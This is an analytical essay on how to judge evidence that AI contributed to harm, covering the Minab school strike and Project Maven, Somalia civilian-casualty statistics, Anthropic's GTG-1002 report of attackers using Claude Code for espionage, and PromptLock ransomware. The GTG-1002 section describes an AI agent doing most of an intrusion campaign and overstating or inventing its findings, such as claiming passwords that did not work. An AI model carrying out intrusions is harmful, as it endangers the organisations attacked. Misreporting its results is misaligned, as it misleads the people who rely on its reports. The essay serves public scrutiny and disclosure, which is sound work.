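On 18 March Albergotti reported the opposite view. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign, blamed the analysts who build target lists years in advance, and he wrote that AI "would not be likely to make" such an error. The IRGC compound was a fixed site that had probably been on CENTCOM's list for a long time, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Software that compared old and new satellite images might have detected the new walls, and a simple internet search might have found the school.

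This is a good argument about what AI could have done if someone had used it to check the site, but it gives little evidence of what AI did. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had requested a computer-vision review, and a platform can pass on a bad entry from a list that people compiled. His conclusion that the early speculation "turned out to be wrong" was therefore premature.

Later reporting explained why the entry was bad. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input.

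In July, three of CNN's sources described another failure. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike*, 2026). Unlike the analyst's note about this building, which reached nobody, these warnings were about the age of the intelligence, and people saw them but carried on.

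In September, Bloomberg published the first news report to attribute a role to AI on the basis of the military's own inquiry, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises their account that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, that Maven included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff trusted those recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

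A newsletter published by Erfan (2026) on 20 September, headed *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, presented the claim as an official accusation, although the Pentagon had published nothing. The newsletter's text lists flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as factors that "contributed".

A general from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version of the review in April, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. In July members of Congress demanded its release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 15 October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections of 3 November. As of 23 October the Pentagon had neither published it nor announced a release date. The same day David Petraeus, a retired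 general, said he believed that a person had made the final decision. His remark is consistent with Bloomberg's report, which also described a human decision, but he was giving an opinion from outside the inquiry.

### In use, applied to the school, or decisive

The reports run together three claims that need separate evidence.

The military was almost certainly using AI on 28 February. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Even the people who blamed human analysts assumed that the military was using Maven.

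AI probably processed this target. The direct evidence comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who were involved in the review and so may have seen the target's file. Hudson provides indirect evidence, writing in a commentary that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If so, a planned strike on the opening day probably went through the platform too. But "supported" could mean anything from proposing a target to displaying it. The many articles that say Maven recommended the school seem to rely on one news organisation's account of one unpublished review, so they count as a single source.

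Whether AI changed the outcome is much less clear. To test for AI contribution, an investigator has to estimate what CENTCOM's staff would have done without Maven. Suppose, using invented figures, that there was an 80 per cent chance they would have put the site on the first day's list, and then an 80 per cent chance they would have overlooked the school. The chance of the same strike is 0.8 times 0.8, or 64 per cent, so the strike would probably have happened anyway and the claim of AI contribution fails. If slower, manual work would have caught the school half the time, the chance falls to 40 per cent and the claim succeeds. The answer therefore depends heavily on how careful the old process was.

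The US military's targeting record was poor. Staff had reviewed the Minab site several times without correcting the database, and in Syria in the mid-2010s target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. In 2015 an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people. A drone strike in Kabul in 2021 killed ten civilians, and Kraus notes that Maven played no part in it. However, a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence, on the first day of a new campaign. It is still unclear whether anyone requested vetting for Minab.

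Maven could also have contributed to the deaths through speed alone, even if all its recommendations matched the list people had drawn up. Without software, staff might have prepared a shorter list for 28 February and left the compound for later. Schools tend to close once bombing begins, so the same mistake a week later might have destroyed an empty building.

The published evidence suggests a roughly even chance that AI contributed to the deaths. Confidence in this estimate is low because a single log could overturn it.

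### Why old data and overreliance can both be causes

The strike may have required both a wrong label in the stale database and blind trust in the software's recommendation. If so, removing either would have prevented the strike, and each would count as a cause under the same test. Newspaper accounts often treat the database and the software as competing explanations, but blaming one does not rule out the other.

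| Change to the events | Would the missiles still have hit the school? |
|---|---|
| The analyst's 2019 note reaches the target database | Almost certainly not |
| Staff compare old satellite images with new ones | Probably not |
| Staff plan without Maven and check just as little | Probably |
| Staff plan without Maven and spend hours on each target | Unclear |

The two bottom rows distinguish a failure of AI from a failure that occurred while staff were using a computer. If staff would have approved the site as a target anyway, Maven was only the software they used to approve it.

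*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) gives an older example of how the two can combine. In 1988 the combat system of the American warship USS *Vincennes* marked an Iranian airliner with the icon of a fighter jet. The crew had data that contradicted the icon, but they shot the aircraft down and killed 290 people. Crootof names automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's conclusions, as a primary cause. Something similar could have happened at CENTCOM. Manson's book quotes an officer in another operation who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

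The CNN report is harder to reconcile with this account, because staff who ignored a platform's warnings were not deferring to it. They may have trusted its recommendations but dismissed its alerts, as people do when alerts appear too often. Or they may have known the intelligence was old and attacked anyway because they were in a hurry, in which case "overreliance on AI" would understate their fault. Officials may find it easier to admit trusting a computer than ignoring its warnings.

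CENTCOM has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. This suggests that its commanders think AI could have caught the error, but it does not show whether AI helped cause it.

### The records that would settle it

Five kinds of record would do more than further interviews:

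1. The history of the target file, with every edit, the date of each satellite image and the name of whoever classified the site.
2. Maven's logs for the site. They should show whether the software proposed it or simply imported it from an existing list, where it ranked, which warnings appeared and whether a language model summarised any documents about it.
3. The approvals, including who accepted the target, how long the file was open, and whether anyone asked for target vetting or a legal review.
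4. Strike plans from before CENTCOM adopted Maven. If the compound was already on a first-day list, the software probably did not put it there.
5. The recommendations that staff rejected while preparing the first day's strikes.

Records of rejected recommendations would help show whether staff relied too heavily on Maven. Suppose it recommended 1,200 sites and staff rejected 200, many of them because the imagery was old. Staff were then evidently checking the recommendations but missed the error at Minab. If they rejected none, the charge of overreliance would be far more credible. The logs also matter because "Maven recommended the school" could mean that the program itself identified the building as a military target, or that it made the different contribution of copying an existing label and sorting the list.

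The Pentagon could publish much of this with names and intelligence methods removed. A summary of the review's conclusions would be less useful, because readers could not tell whether "overreliance" came from the logs or from interviewees' impressions.

### A vehicle that people had missed

AI's contribution is easier to show when software finds something people missed. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven's algorithms detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The strike killed two farm workers and tore off the right arm of a third man, Barakat, who said they were on their way home.

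If that account is right, it is evidence that the software made a difference, because nobody had seen the vehicle before the software detected it. The evidence is not conclusive, since a helicopter crew might still have spotted the vehicle a minute later. The detail about Maven comes from Manson's book, which appeared more than six years after the raid. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

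Officials rarely comment on the use of AI in particular strikes. Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, describes one exception. In February 2024, CENTCOM's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify targets for a series of strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty in those strikes, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The officer's statement is good evidence that AI was involved in the series, but to show that it contributed to al-Rawi's death, an investigator would have to know whether Maven had picked out the place where he died.

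### Maven in Somalia

When no single case can be resolved, a researcher can look for a pattern across many. On 18 November 2026 The Intercept and Airwars published Shabibi's analysis of American strikes in Somalia, where the military had been fighting the armed group al-Shabaab. Maven's software reached American special forces at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi compared the two years before that month with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, from which the deaths per strike follow by division:

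| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi concluded that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He did not claim that Maven caused the increase in civilian deaths. He wrote that other factors had contributed, and that establishing AI's role from a large enough sample was "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the timing, but many readers will take it to mean that AI caused the rise.

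A before-and-after comparison shows that something changed, but it can show the cause only if nothing else relevant changed at the same time, or if the researcher can subtract the effects of those other changes.

The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the additional deaths. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 come from the higher number of deaths per strike. A single attack on a crowded house could kill 19 people, so these deaths are weak evidence that strikes in general had become more dangerous.

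The share of strikes that harmed civilians is less sensitive to a single attack with many casualties, but the numbers are small. About 9 of 64 strikes harmed civilians (one in seven), compared with about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the underlying risk had stayed the same, there would still be a quarter to a third chance of seeing a gap at least this wide.

### Other explanations for the rise

Looser rules for strikes are the obvious alternative explanation for the harm in Somalia. The War Horse reports that in late March 2017 Trump designated parts of the country an "area of active hostilities", which gave commanders more freedom to attack. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also moved approval of strikes further down the chain of command.

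The directive came about eight months before Maven, so roughly 16 of the 24 months in the "before" period fell under the strict rules, while the whole "after" period fell under the loose ones. Even without Maven, the comparison would probably have shown a rise.

Amnesty International separately counted at least 35 air strikes in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018. The Mail & Guardian, which reports these counts, describes the 2017 figure as already a rise. Maven was in Somalia for at most a month of 2017, so the increase began before the software arrived, although it continued afterwards. Amnesty and Airwars count differently, so their totals cannot be combined, but the order of events suggests that the directive was the main cause.

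The number of strikes is a harder rival explanation to assess, because Maven's aims included finding more targets and speeding up attacks. If the software led to more strikes, the deaths in those strikes are part of its effect, and an analyst who looks only at deaths per strike will miss them. But it would be wrong to count those deaths against Maven if the directive led to the additional strikes. An analyst cannot tell from the casualty figures alone whether the software or the directive was responsible.

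It is also unclear how much anyone used Maven in Somalia. According to Kraus, the special operators first found the software useless and disconnected it. Manson writes that "[i]t may as well have been in a closet". The operators later found that it sometimes helped by spotting people and vehicles, and during one live raid it detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen, but more than half of its detections were wrong. Some of the 153 strikes must have taken place while Maven was unplugged or ignored. If civilian deaths rose just as fast in those months, Maven was not the reason. Nobody has published the date on which the operators reconnected it, which would help to test this.

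A tool with that error rate could plausibly have caused harm if commanders trusted its output. Their decision to unplug it suggests that at first they did not, in which case it could have had very little effect.

Airwars's counts include alleged strikes that the United States has not acknowledged. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* (2024) shows how this can distort a trend. Airwars recorded 20 strikes in 2022 and 47 in 2023, but the number that the United States had declared rose only from 13 to 15. By then, several forces could carry out such strikes, including Turkey with its drones, and some entries inferred an American role from Somali references to "international partners". New America warned that such broad criteria make it harder to compare even different periods of the same war.

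That critique mainly concerns 2023, and the reports it cites of an active Turkish role date only from that year, so it may apply less to 2015–2019. Shabibi's comparison would still be stronger if he repeated it with declared strikes alone and got a similar result.

Official casualty figures cannot show whether Maven contributed to civilian harm in Somalia. In early 2020 US Africa Command, which runs operations there, admitted to only two civilian casualties in the country in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed on 1 April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). Airwars thought the true number of deaths could be up to 6,800 per cent higher, or nearly 140. The command's count of no civilian casualties before Maven and two after it is useless as a trend. When Amnesty presented its own findings, the command cited intelligence it could not disclose and said the findings did not "appear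 likely".

The same uncertainty weakens the case for Maven's benefits. If the looser rules alone would have led to 100 civilian deaths, a toll of 79 would mean that the software saved lives, but the data neither support nor exclude this. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but it offered no figures. The article contains no reply from the Pentagon.

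A better study would add a comparison group. Suppose that in another country, where the rules loosened at the same time but Maven had not arrived, deaths per strike rose from 0.40 to 0.50. Somalia's rate rose by about 0.13, so only 0.03 could be attributed to Maven, or about four deaths over 153 strikes. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two places would have followed similar trends without Maven. It would suit Maven's rollout well because the software spread to more than 60 sites during 2018, so an analyst could compare places that received it early with those that received it late. Outsiders cannot do this properly because the number of strikes that Maven aided is still classified, as Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the article.

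## The GTG-1002 hacking campaign: when the AI company holds the evidence

The military holds the records that would show what Maven did, but when hackers misuse a commercial AI model, the company that sells it holds the records and decides how much anyone else sees. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had disrupted what it believed was the first large cyberattack in which AI did most of the work. It called the attackers GTG-1002, from "generative threat group", its label for people it has caught abusing AI.

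Nearly everything the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic. The AI Incident Database lists 34 reports on the incident, including BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), but a news story that repeats the company's account adds no evidence for it.

### What Anthropic announced

In Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company wrote that it had detected the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days mapping it and banning accounts. The attackers were using Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands on a computer as well as write programs. The announcement made four main claims:

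- The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.
- They broke into a "handful" of them.
- Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps.
- The attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, a judgement in which Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in a shorter web summary with the same title.

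Some news stories got the second claim wrong. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by saying the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* said the attack had ultimately been prevented.

Anthropic also made a mistake in its web summary, which first said Claude made thousands of requests per second. The next day Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate hundreds of times lower. Mike Bell, founder of the security firm Suzu Labs, had repeated the first figure in SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*. The full report gives the lower rate, so a careful reader might have noticed the conflict, but only Anthropic could say which figure was right.

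### What the company's records can show

Anthropic's records of Claude Code use include prompts, outputs, account data and whatever the user's computer sends back after running a command. The company may therefore see part of what happened on a victim's system.

| Claim | What the records show directly | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 targets | The organisations named in the attackers' instructions | Targets the attackers pursued without Claude |
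| A handful of breaches | Data that came back to Claude, apparently from the victims' systems | Whether the data was real, and what the attackers did with it afterwards |
| 80 to 90 per cent of the work | The number and timing of requests, and how often a person stepped in | Work that people did outside Claude |
| A Chinese state sponsor | Language, working hours, account details, choice of targets | Who employed the operators |

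The records are most reliable on whether AI was involved, because a company that finds its model's answers in its own logs can hardly be wrong that somebody used the model.

They are weaker evidence of a breach, partly because Claude, according to Anthropic, frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. Counting the successes in Claude's summaries would therefore give too high a total. A file retrieved from a target is better evidence, although some organisations set up decoy systems full of worthless data.

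The best evidence would combine the company's logs with the victim's. Suppose Anthropic's log shows Claude issuing a command at 14:03:07, and the victim's server log shows a matching request at 14:03:08. Coincidence could explain one such match, but not 50 in a row. The victim's log would show that the event happened, and Anthropic's would show that AI was involved. Anthropic notified affected organisations and may have made such comparisons, but it did not explain how it had validated the intrusions or name any victims.

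Anthropic also never defined what the figure of 80 to 90 per cent was a percentage of. The full report applies it to "tactical work" and the web summary to the whole campaign. In one of two sample operations described in the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes; in the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, people did 3 to 5 per cent of the work in these examples, well below the 10 to 20 per cent that Anthropic estimated for the campaign. Either the examples are unusual or the company was measuring something other than time.

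Counting preparation increases the human share of the work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, and that people did it. As a hypothetical example, if people spent 300 hours building the software and Claude did 85 per cent of the 1,000 hours of work in the attacks, Claude's share of the total would be 850 of 1,300 hours, or about 65 per cent.

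Anthropic also wrote that the pace of the operation "proves" that the AI was working autonomously. Nobody could have typed each request at a rate of several a second, but an ordinary program can send requests that fast while making every decision by a fixed rule. A reader would need to see some of the exchanges to tell whether Claude chose the next step or only carried out one that the software had chosen, and Anthropic, which has the exchanges, published none of them.

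### Who the attackers worked for

The full report gives no reasons for blaming China, but Klein gave CyberScoop several. He said the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and their targets were ones that China's Ministry of State Security would want. They mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to do nothing on a Chinese holiday. He said there was more evidence that he could not reveal.

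The working hours are evidence of where the attackers were, but Taiwan and Singapore are in the same time zone as China, and the hours don't show who paid the attackers. The holiday narrows down the location, but employees of a private Chinese company would have had the day off too. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, though nobody can assess it without knowing which servers Klein meant and who else had used them.

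OpenAI had been more cautious about attribution a month earlier. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts whose users wrote in Korean, worked hours that fitted North Korea's time zone or China's, and overlapped with a campaign that the security firm Trellix had documented. This was consistent with North Korean hackers, but OpenAI wrote that it was "not able to independently make an attribution". Anthropic may have had better evidence, but its readers cannot tell. In September 2026, Anthropic referred to the GTG-1002 operation as a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign without saying whether its confidence had changed.

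Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would more naturally build its own tools than use an American model whose maker could monitor its activity, and she suspected that the attackers wanted to be noticed. But they may just have wanted a good model. OpenAI had already reported that hackers with apparent links to Chinese intelligence were using ChatGPT, so GTG-1002 would not have been the only group to risk being monitored by an American company.

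Account records can even point to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign using access keys stolen from paying customers, so the activity appeared under the customers' names. Anthropic also accuses the Chinese AI company Moonshot of secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude. Those customers did not know that Anthropic would receive their requests.

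### The objections and the replies

Security researchers complained most about the lack of indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that without these indicators, other organisations could not tell whether the same attackers had hit them too.

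Published indicators would also have let outsiders test part of Anthropic's account. If a company unknown to Anthropic had found traffic from the listed servers in its September 2025 logs, that would have been independent evidence of the campaign, though not of Claude's role in it.

Other critics pointed to Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an American senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack. The security researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a marketing stunt. Anthropic did stand to gain, since its report makes Claude look formidable and recommends AI for cyber defence, which Anthropic sells. But the report could also put off customers, because it told governments and large companies that hackers had used Anthropic's product against organisations like theirs. LeCun had an interest too, since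 Meta competed with Anthropic. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to want an outside check of its claims, but it is weak evidence that they are false.

Anthropic's defenders had three replies. Bell suggested that victims might need to finish their own investigations before speaking publicly, and that governments coordinate carefully before they accuse another state. A list of attacked servers could also identify a victim that had asked for confidentiality. Anthropic had also shared some of the evidence. It notified the authorities, and Klein told CyberScoop that it had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements.

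These replies justify withholding the victims' names and perhaps, for a time, the indicators. They don't explain why the report left out the attackers' working hours, which Klein gave a reporter soon afterwards, or why it didn't define the 80 to 90 per cent figure. Private sharing protects the organisations that receive the information, but it gives the public no more reason to believe the claim unless a recipient says what it found.

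A case from the previous month had better support. The security firm Volexity published indicators for a suspected Chinese group it calls UTA0388 and concluded from the group's nonsensical decisions, its pace and the variety of its campaigns that it was using language models. Volexity acknowledged that no single clue was conclusive. OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with the group's. At least one was registered with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. The two companies may have shared information, but Volexity could see what reached the targets, while OpenAI could see what the users had asked its model to write.

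### Doubts about what AI could do

Some people doubted that an AI model could have done what Anthropic described. Murray thought that Claude Code could perform many of the tasks but questioned whether the attackers had got it to do them more reliably than it usually did. Others complained instead that the techniques were so ordinary that the report contained no news.

The doubt about capability is now out of date. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a newer Claude model that finds and exploits software flaws almost as well as the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a theft in which criminals took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

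The objection about disclosure still stands despite this progress. Anthropic's account is more plausible now that AI can run such an attack, but this does not show how many organisations GTG-1002 breached or who employed its operators. If anything, disclosure is more important now, because readers have little reason to question a false report that they would have resisted when such attacks were thought impossible.

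### How company reports have changed

Anthropic's September 2026 report answers several of the complaints. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from hacking and fraud to weapons development.

| | Anthropic on GTG-1002 (2025) | Anthropic (2026) | OpenAI (2025–2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Shared privately | Published for many cases, with some held back for partners | Mostly shared with partners |
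| Attribution | High confidence, no reasons in the report | Reasons in many cases, with levels of confidence in some | Reasons given, and sometimes no attribution |
| Outside evidence | None cited | Microsoft, journalists, researchers, a tip from OpenAI | Security firms, the FBI, a French government agency |
| Effect | A "handful" of breaches | Ratings of reach for influence operations | Ratings of reach for influence operations |

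In the espionage case GTG-20006, by contrast, readers can compare Anthropic's account with Microsoft's. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator, using the name "JackPoterz", who targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. It calls its attribution "consistent with public reporting" that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian intelligence. It also cites a July 2026 report in which Microsoft described the same method of stealing data and delivering malware. The two accounts aren't fully independent, because Anthropic had Microsoft's report when it wrote its own, but Microsoft did not need Claude's logs to see the attacks.

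The indicators vary in usefulness. For a network of deceptive dating apps, Anthropic lists web domains, a network address and the names of app packages, all of which a defender can search for. It says it gave some further details only to Apple and Google. For a Chinese operation that compiled files on religious leaders, the indicators are things like target categories and typical vocabulary, which may help an analyst recognise the operation but can't be looked up in a server log.

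Anthropic now also accuses companies by name, including an advertising agency in France, a technology firm in Istanbul and several Chinese AI developers. The report includes no response from any of them, though the UN's standards for sanctions panels would require one. The omission is most serious for the AI developers, because they compete with Anthropic. Anthropic accuses them of using fake accounts to collect Claude's answers in bulk and train their own models on them. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that three American security agencies had made a similar accusation against Chinese AI companies that week. This would be good corroboration if the agencies had their own evidence, but they may have relied on what the American companies told them.

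The same article says the Russian-aligned campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's figure includes organisations that appeared only in the attackers' plans. As in 2025, a count of targets was reported as something closer to a count of victims.

### Matching a model's answers to public posts

Influence operations are easier to check than espionage because the people behind them have to publish something. If a company finds that its model produced the text of a public post before the post was published, it has strong evidence that AI wrote the post. The timing matters because users also paste published posts into chatbots to have them translated or summarised.

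Anthropic found a post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa that matched Claude's text exactly. Another match, on a Telegram channel linked to Sputnik's Moldovan service, had about 2,000 views. The company acknowledges that it can no longer see an influence operation itself once the operation goes live, so it relies on public material and other companies' data after that. It also could not tell how much of the outlets' output had passed through Claude.

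OpenAI was making such matches before the GTG-1002 report. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the six-category Breakout Scale to rate an operation's effect. Category One means that the content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean a wider spread. Outsiders can dispute these ratings. In 2024 OpenAI put a Russian operation called "Stop News" in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have formed partnerships with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operation had exploited flaws in the sites to add its content without permission. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two.

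That correction was possible because the evidence was public. No outsider could have corrected the number of GTG-1002's victims in the same way.

Public evidence also lets readers find inconsistencies and weak links. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two sets of accounts that probably originated in China. One produced posts blaming data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI rates the activity as Category One, which it describes as "spanning one platform", although it says earlier that the data-centre content appeared on several. It also connects the second campaign to accounts on X that falsely claimed someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of those accounts seems to have posted text from ChatGPT, so the link depends on who reposted whom. OpenAI was the target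 of these posts and wants to build data centres, so it had an interest in exposing both campaigns. It was nevertheless restrained about attribution, saying that it could not establish which institution the second group worked for and that a shared image was "insufficient to conclusively establish" a link to an earlier operation.

Scams are harder to measure because the payments happen outside the AI company's systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating service, probably run from Cambodia, that seemed to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI warns that its main evidence is what the scammers typed, which it could not verify. A scammer reporting to a boss may exaggerate. The FBI had issued a public warning about a second scam, in which people posed as lawyers who could recover stolen money.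 The warning is good evidence that the scam existed, but only OpenAI's records show that the scammers used ChatGPT.

Companies can sometimes infer what happened offline from what users ask next. Anthropic says that a group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket and test-fired one. The group came back within hours to find out what had gone wrong, so Anthropic believes the test failed. This is a reasonable inference, though a user might ask the same questions after a partial success. Anthropic points out that governments and UN panels have usually uncovered weapons programmes through recovered hardware. If investigators recovered one of the group's rockets, they could compare its software with the code in Anthropic's logs.

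### Which cases companies see and publish

An AI company sees only its own users. Anthropic acknowledged this limit in its account of GTG-1002, but wrote in the same sentence that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". It gave no evidence from any other model.

Companies also choose which of their cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. OpenAI calls its examples of Chinese government use a limited snapshot. Counting the published cases by country would therefore show little about where misuse comes from. Both companies bar users in China, for example, so they probably look harder at accounts that seem to be Chinese. The reports also leave out any misuse the companies failed to detect, and some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores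 no prompts.

Readers can better judge how common misuse is when a company also publishes the total number of cases it found. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Without that figure, readers might take its five worrying biology cases as typical.

Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They recorded 13,873 actions and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second.

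The 832 accounts are still not a random sample. Anthropic included only those it had enough detail to classify, which probably favours busy users. The study acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise. The odds that an account was in the riskier group rose by a factor of roughly 2.5, from about 0.5 to about 1.3. If the true mix of users never changed, Anthropic must have become about two and a half times better at catching and describing the riskier accounts relative to the others. A change that large in six months is possible but would be surprising, so some of the increase is probably real. The study's further claim that the number of riskier users is growing has less support, because it reports only their share in each period.

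GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. The score doesn't corroborate the 2025 report, because the same company, Anthropic, calculated it from the same investigation. The scoring method adds up the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score fairly high with no known victim. Anthropic designed the method this way to flag dangerous behaviour early, and says that a score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It anonymised the data, so outsiders can study the patterns but cannot check any account's score against what its user did.

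### What a provider could disclose, and to whom

A company could release different parts of the evidence to the public, to vetted researchers and to the authorities, so it does not have to choose between publishing its logs and asking to be trusted.

The public needs enough to see what each claim is based on. For GTG-1002, Anthropic could have published:

- how it confirmed the breaches, for instance from victims' logs or only from Claude's;
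- what the 80 to 90 per cent measured;
- the main reasons for blaming a Chinese state group, and what else might explain them;
- indicators, once the attackers had stopped using the servers or the victims had secured their systems;
- how many similar cases it had investigated and why it chose this one.

It could also have published a hash of the archived logs, so that a court or researcher who saw the logs years later could check that they had not changed since. The hash would not show that the archive was complete.

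Vetted researchers could see some of the exchanges, with victims' names and dangerous technical details removed, under an agreement that lets them publish their conclusions without the company's approval. They could then test the disputed figure. If they drew 200 of the campaign's actions at random and judged that Claude, rather than a person, had decided on 170 of them, Claude's share would be 85 per cent, with a margin of error of about five points. The company should not pick the sample, because it could favour the most impressive sessions. Guru and colleagues shared some of their results with Verizon for its annual report on data breaches, but sharing results does not let others check the logs behind them.

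The authorities need the victims' names, the full logs, and the account and payment details. They can ask victims for their own logs and obtain records from the firms that rented servers to the attackers, which an AI company usually cannot do. Police investigating an ordinary crime may also obtain a suspect's chat records. Anthropic's public report does not name the researchers, institutions or countries in its biology cases, because the scientists may have meant no harm, but Anthropic gave its findings to government authorities in at least one case.

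An agency that has checked the evidence could say so without identifying anyone. A statement such as "we have confirmed intrusions at four organisations from their own records" would have settled one of the main questions about GTG-1002. The agency should say separately whether it agrees with the AI company about who sponsored the campaign, because finding an intruder in a victim's logs does not reveal who the intruder works for, and a government may have its own reasons for blaming a rival.

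## PromptLock and the 80 per cent ransomware figure: two claims that were corrected

Malware analysts often work from files that other experts can also download and examine, whereas an AI company can keep its logs private. In August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, the "first AI-powered ransomware". Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. A week later ESET reported that PromptLock closely resembled a laboratory prototype from New York University (NYU). At the end of October, MIT's business school withdrew a paper that attributed about 80 per cent of ransomware attacks to AI.

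### A real program without a crime

ESET found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a Google site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. ESET (2025) published hashes of seven samples, so other analysts could find the same files and confirm that the program called a language model. This was excellent evidence of AI involvement in the code. Provider records could not have added to it, because anyone can download the model and run it on their own machine.

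According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, the only other thing ESET knew was that somebody in the United States had uploaded the program. ESET had not seen it in any attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. The company said so from the start, but its press release put this caveat last among five summary points, under a headline about a discovery.

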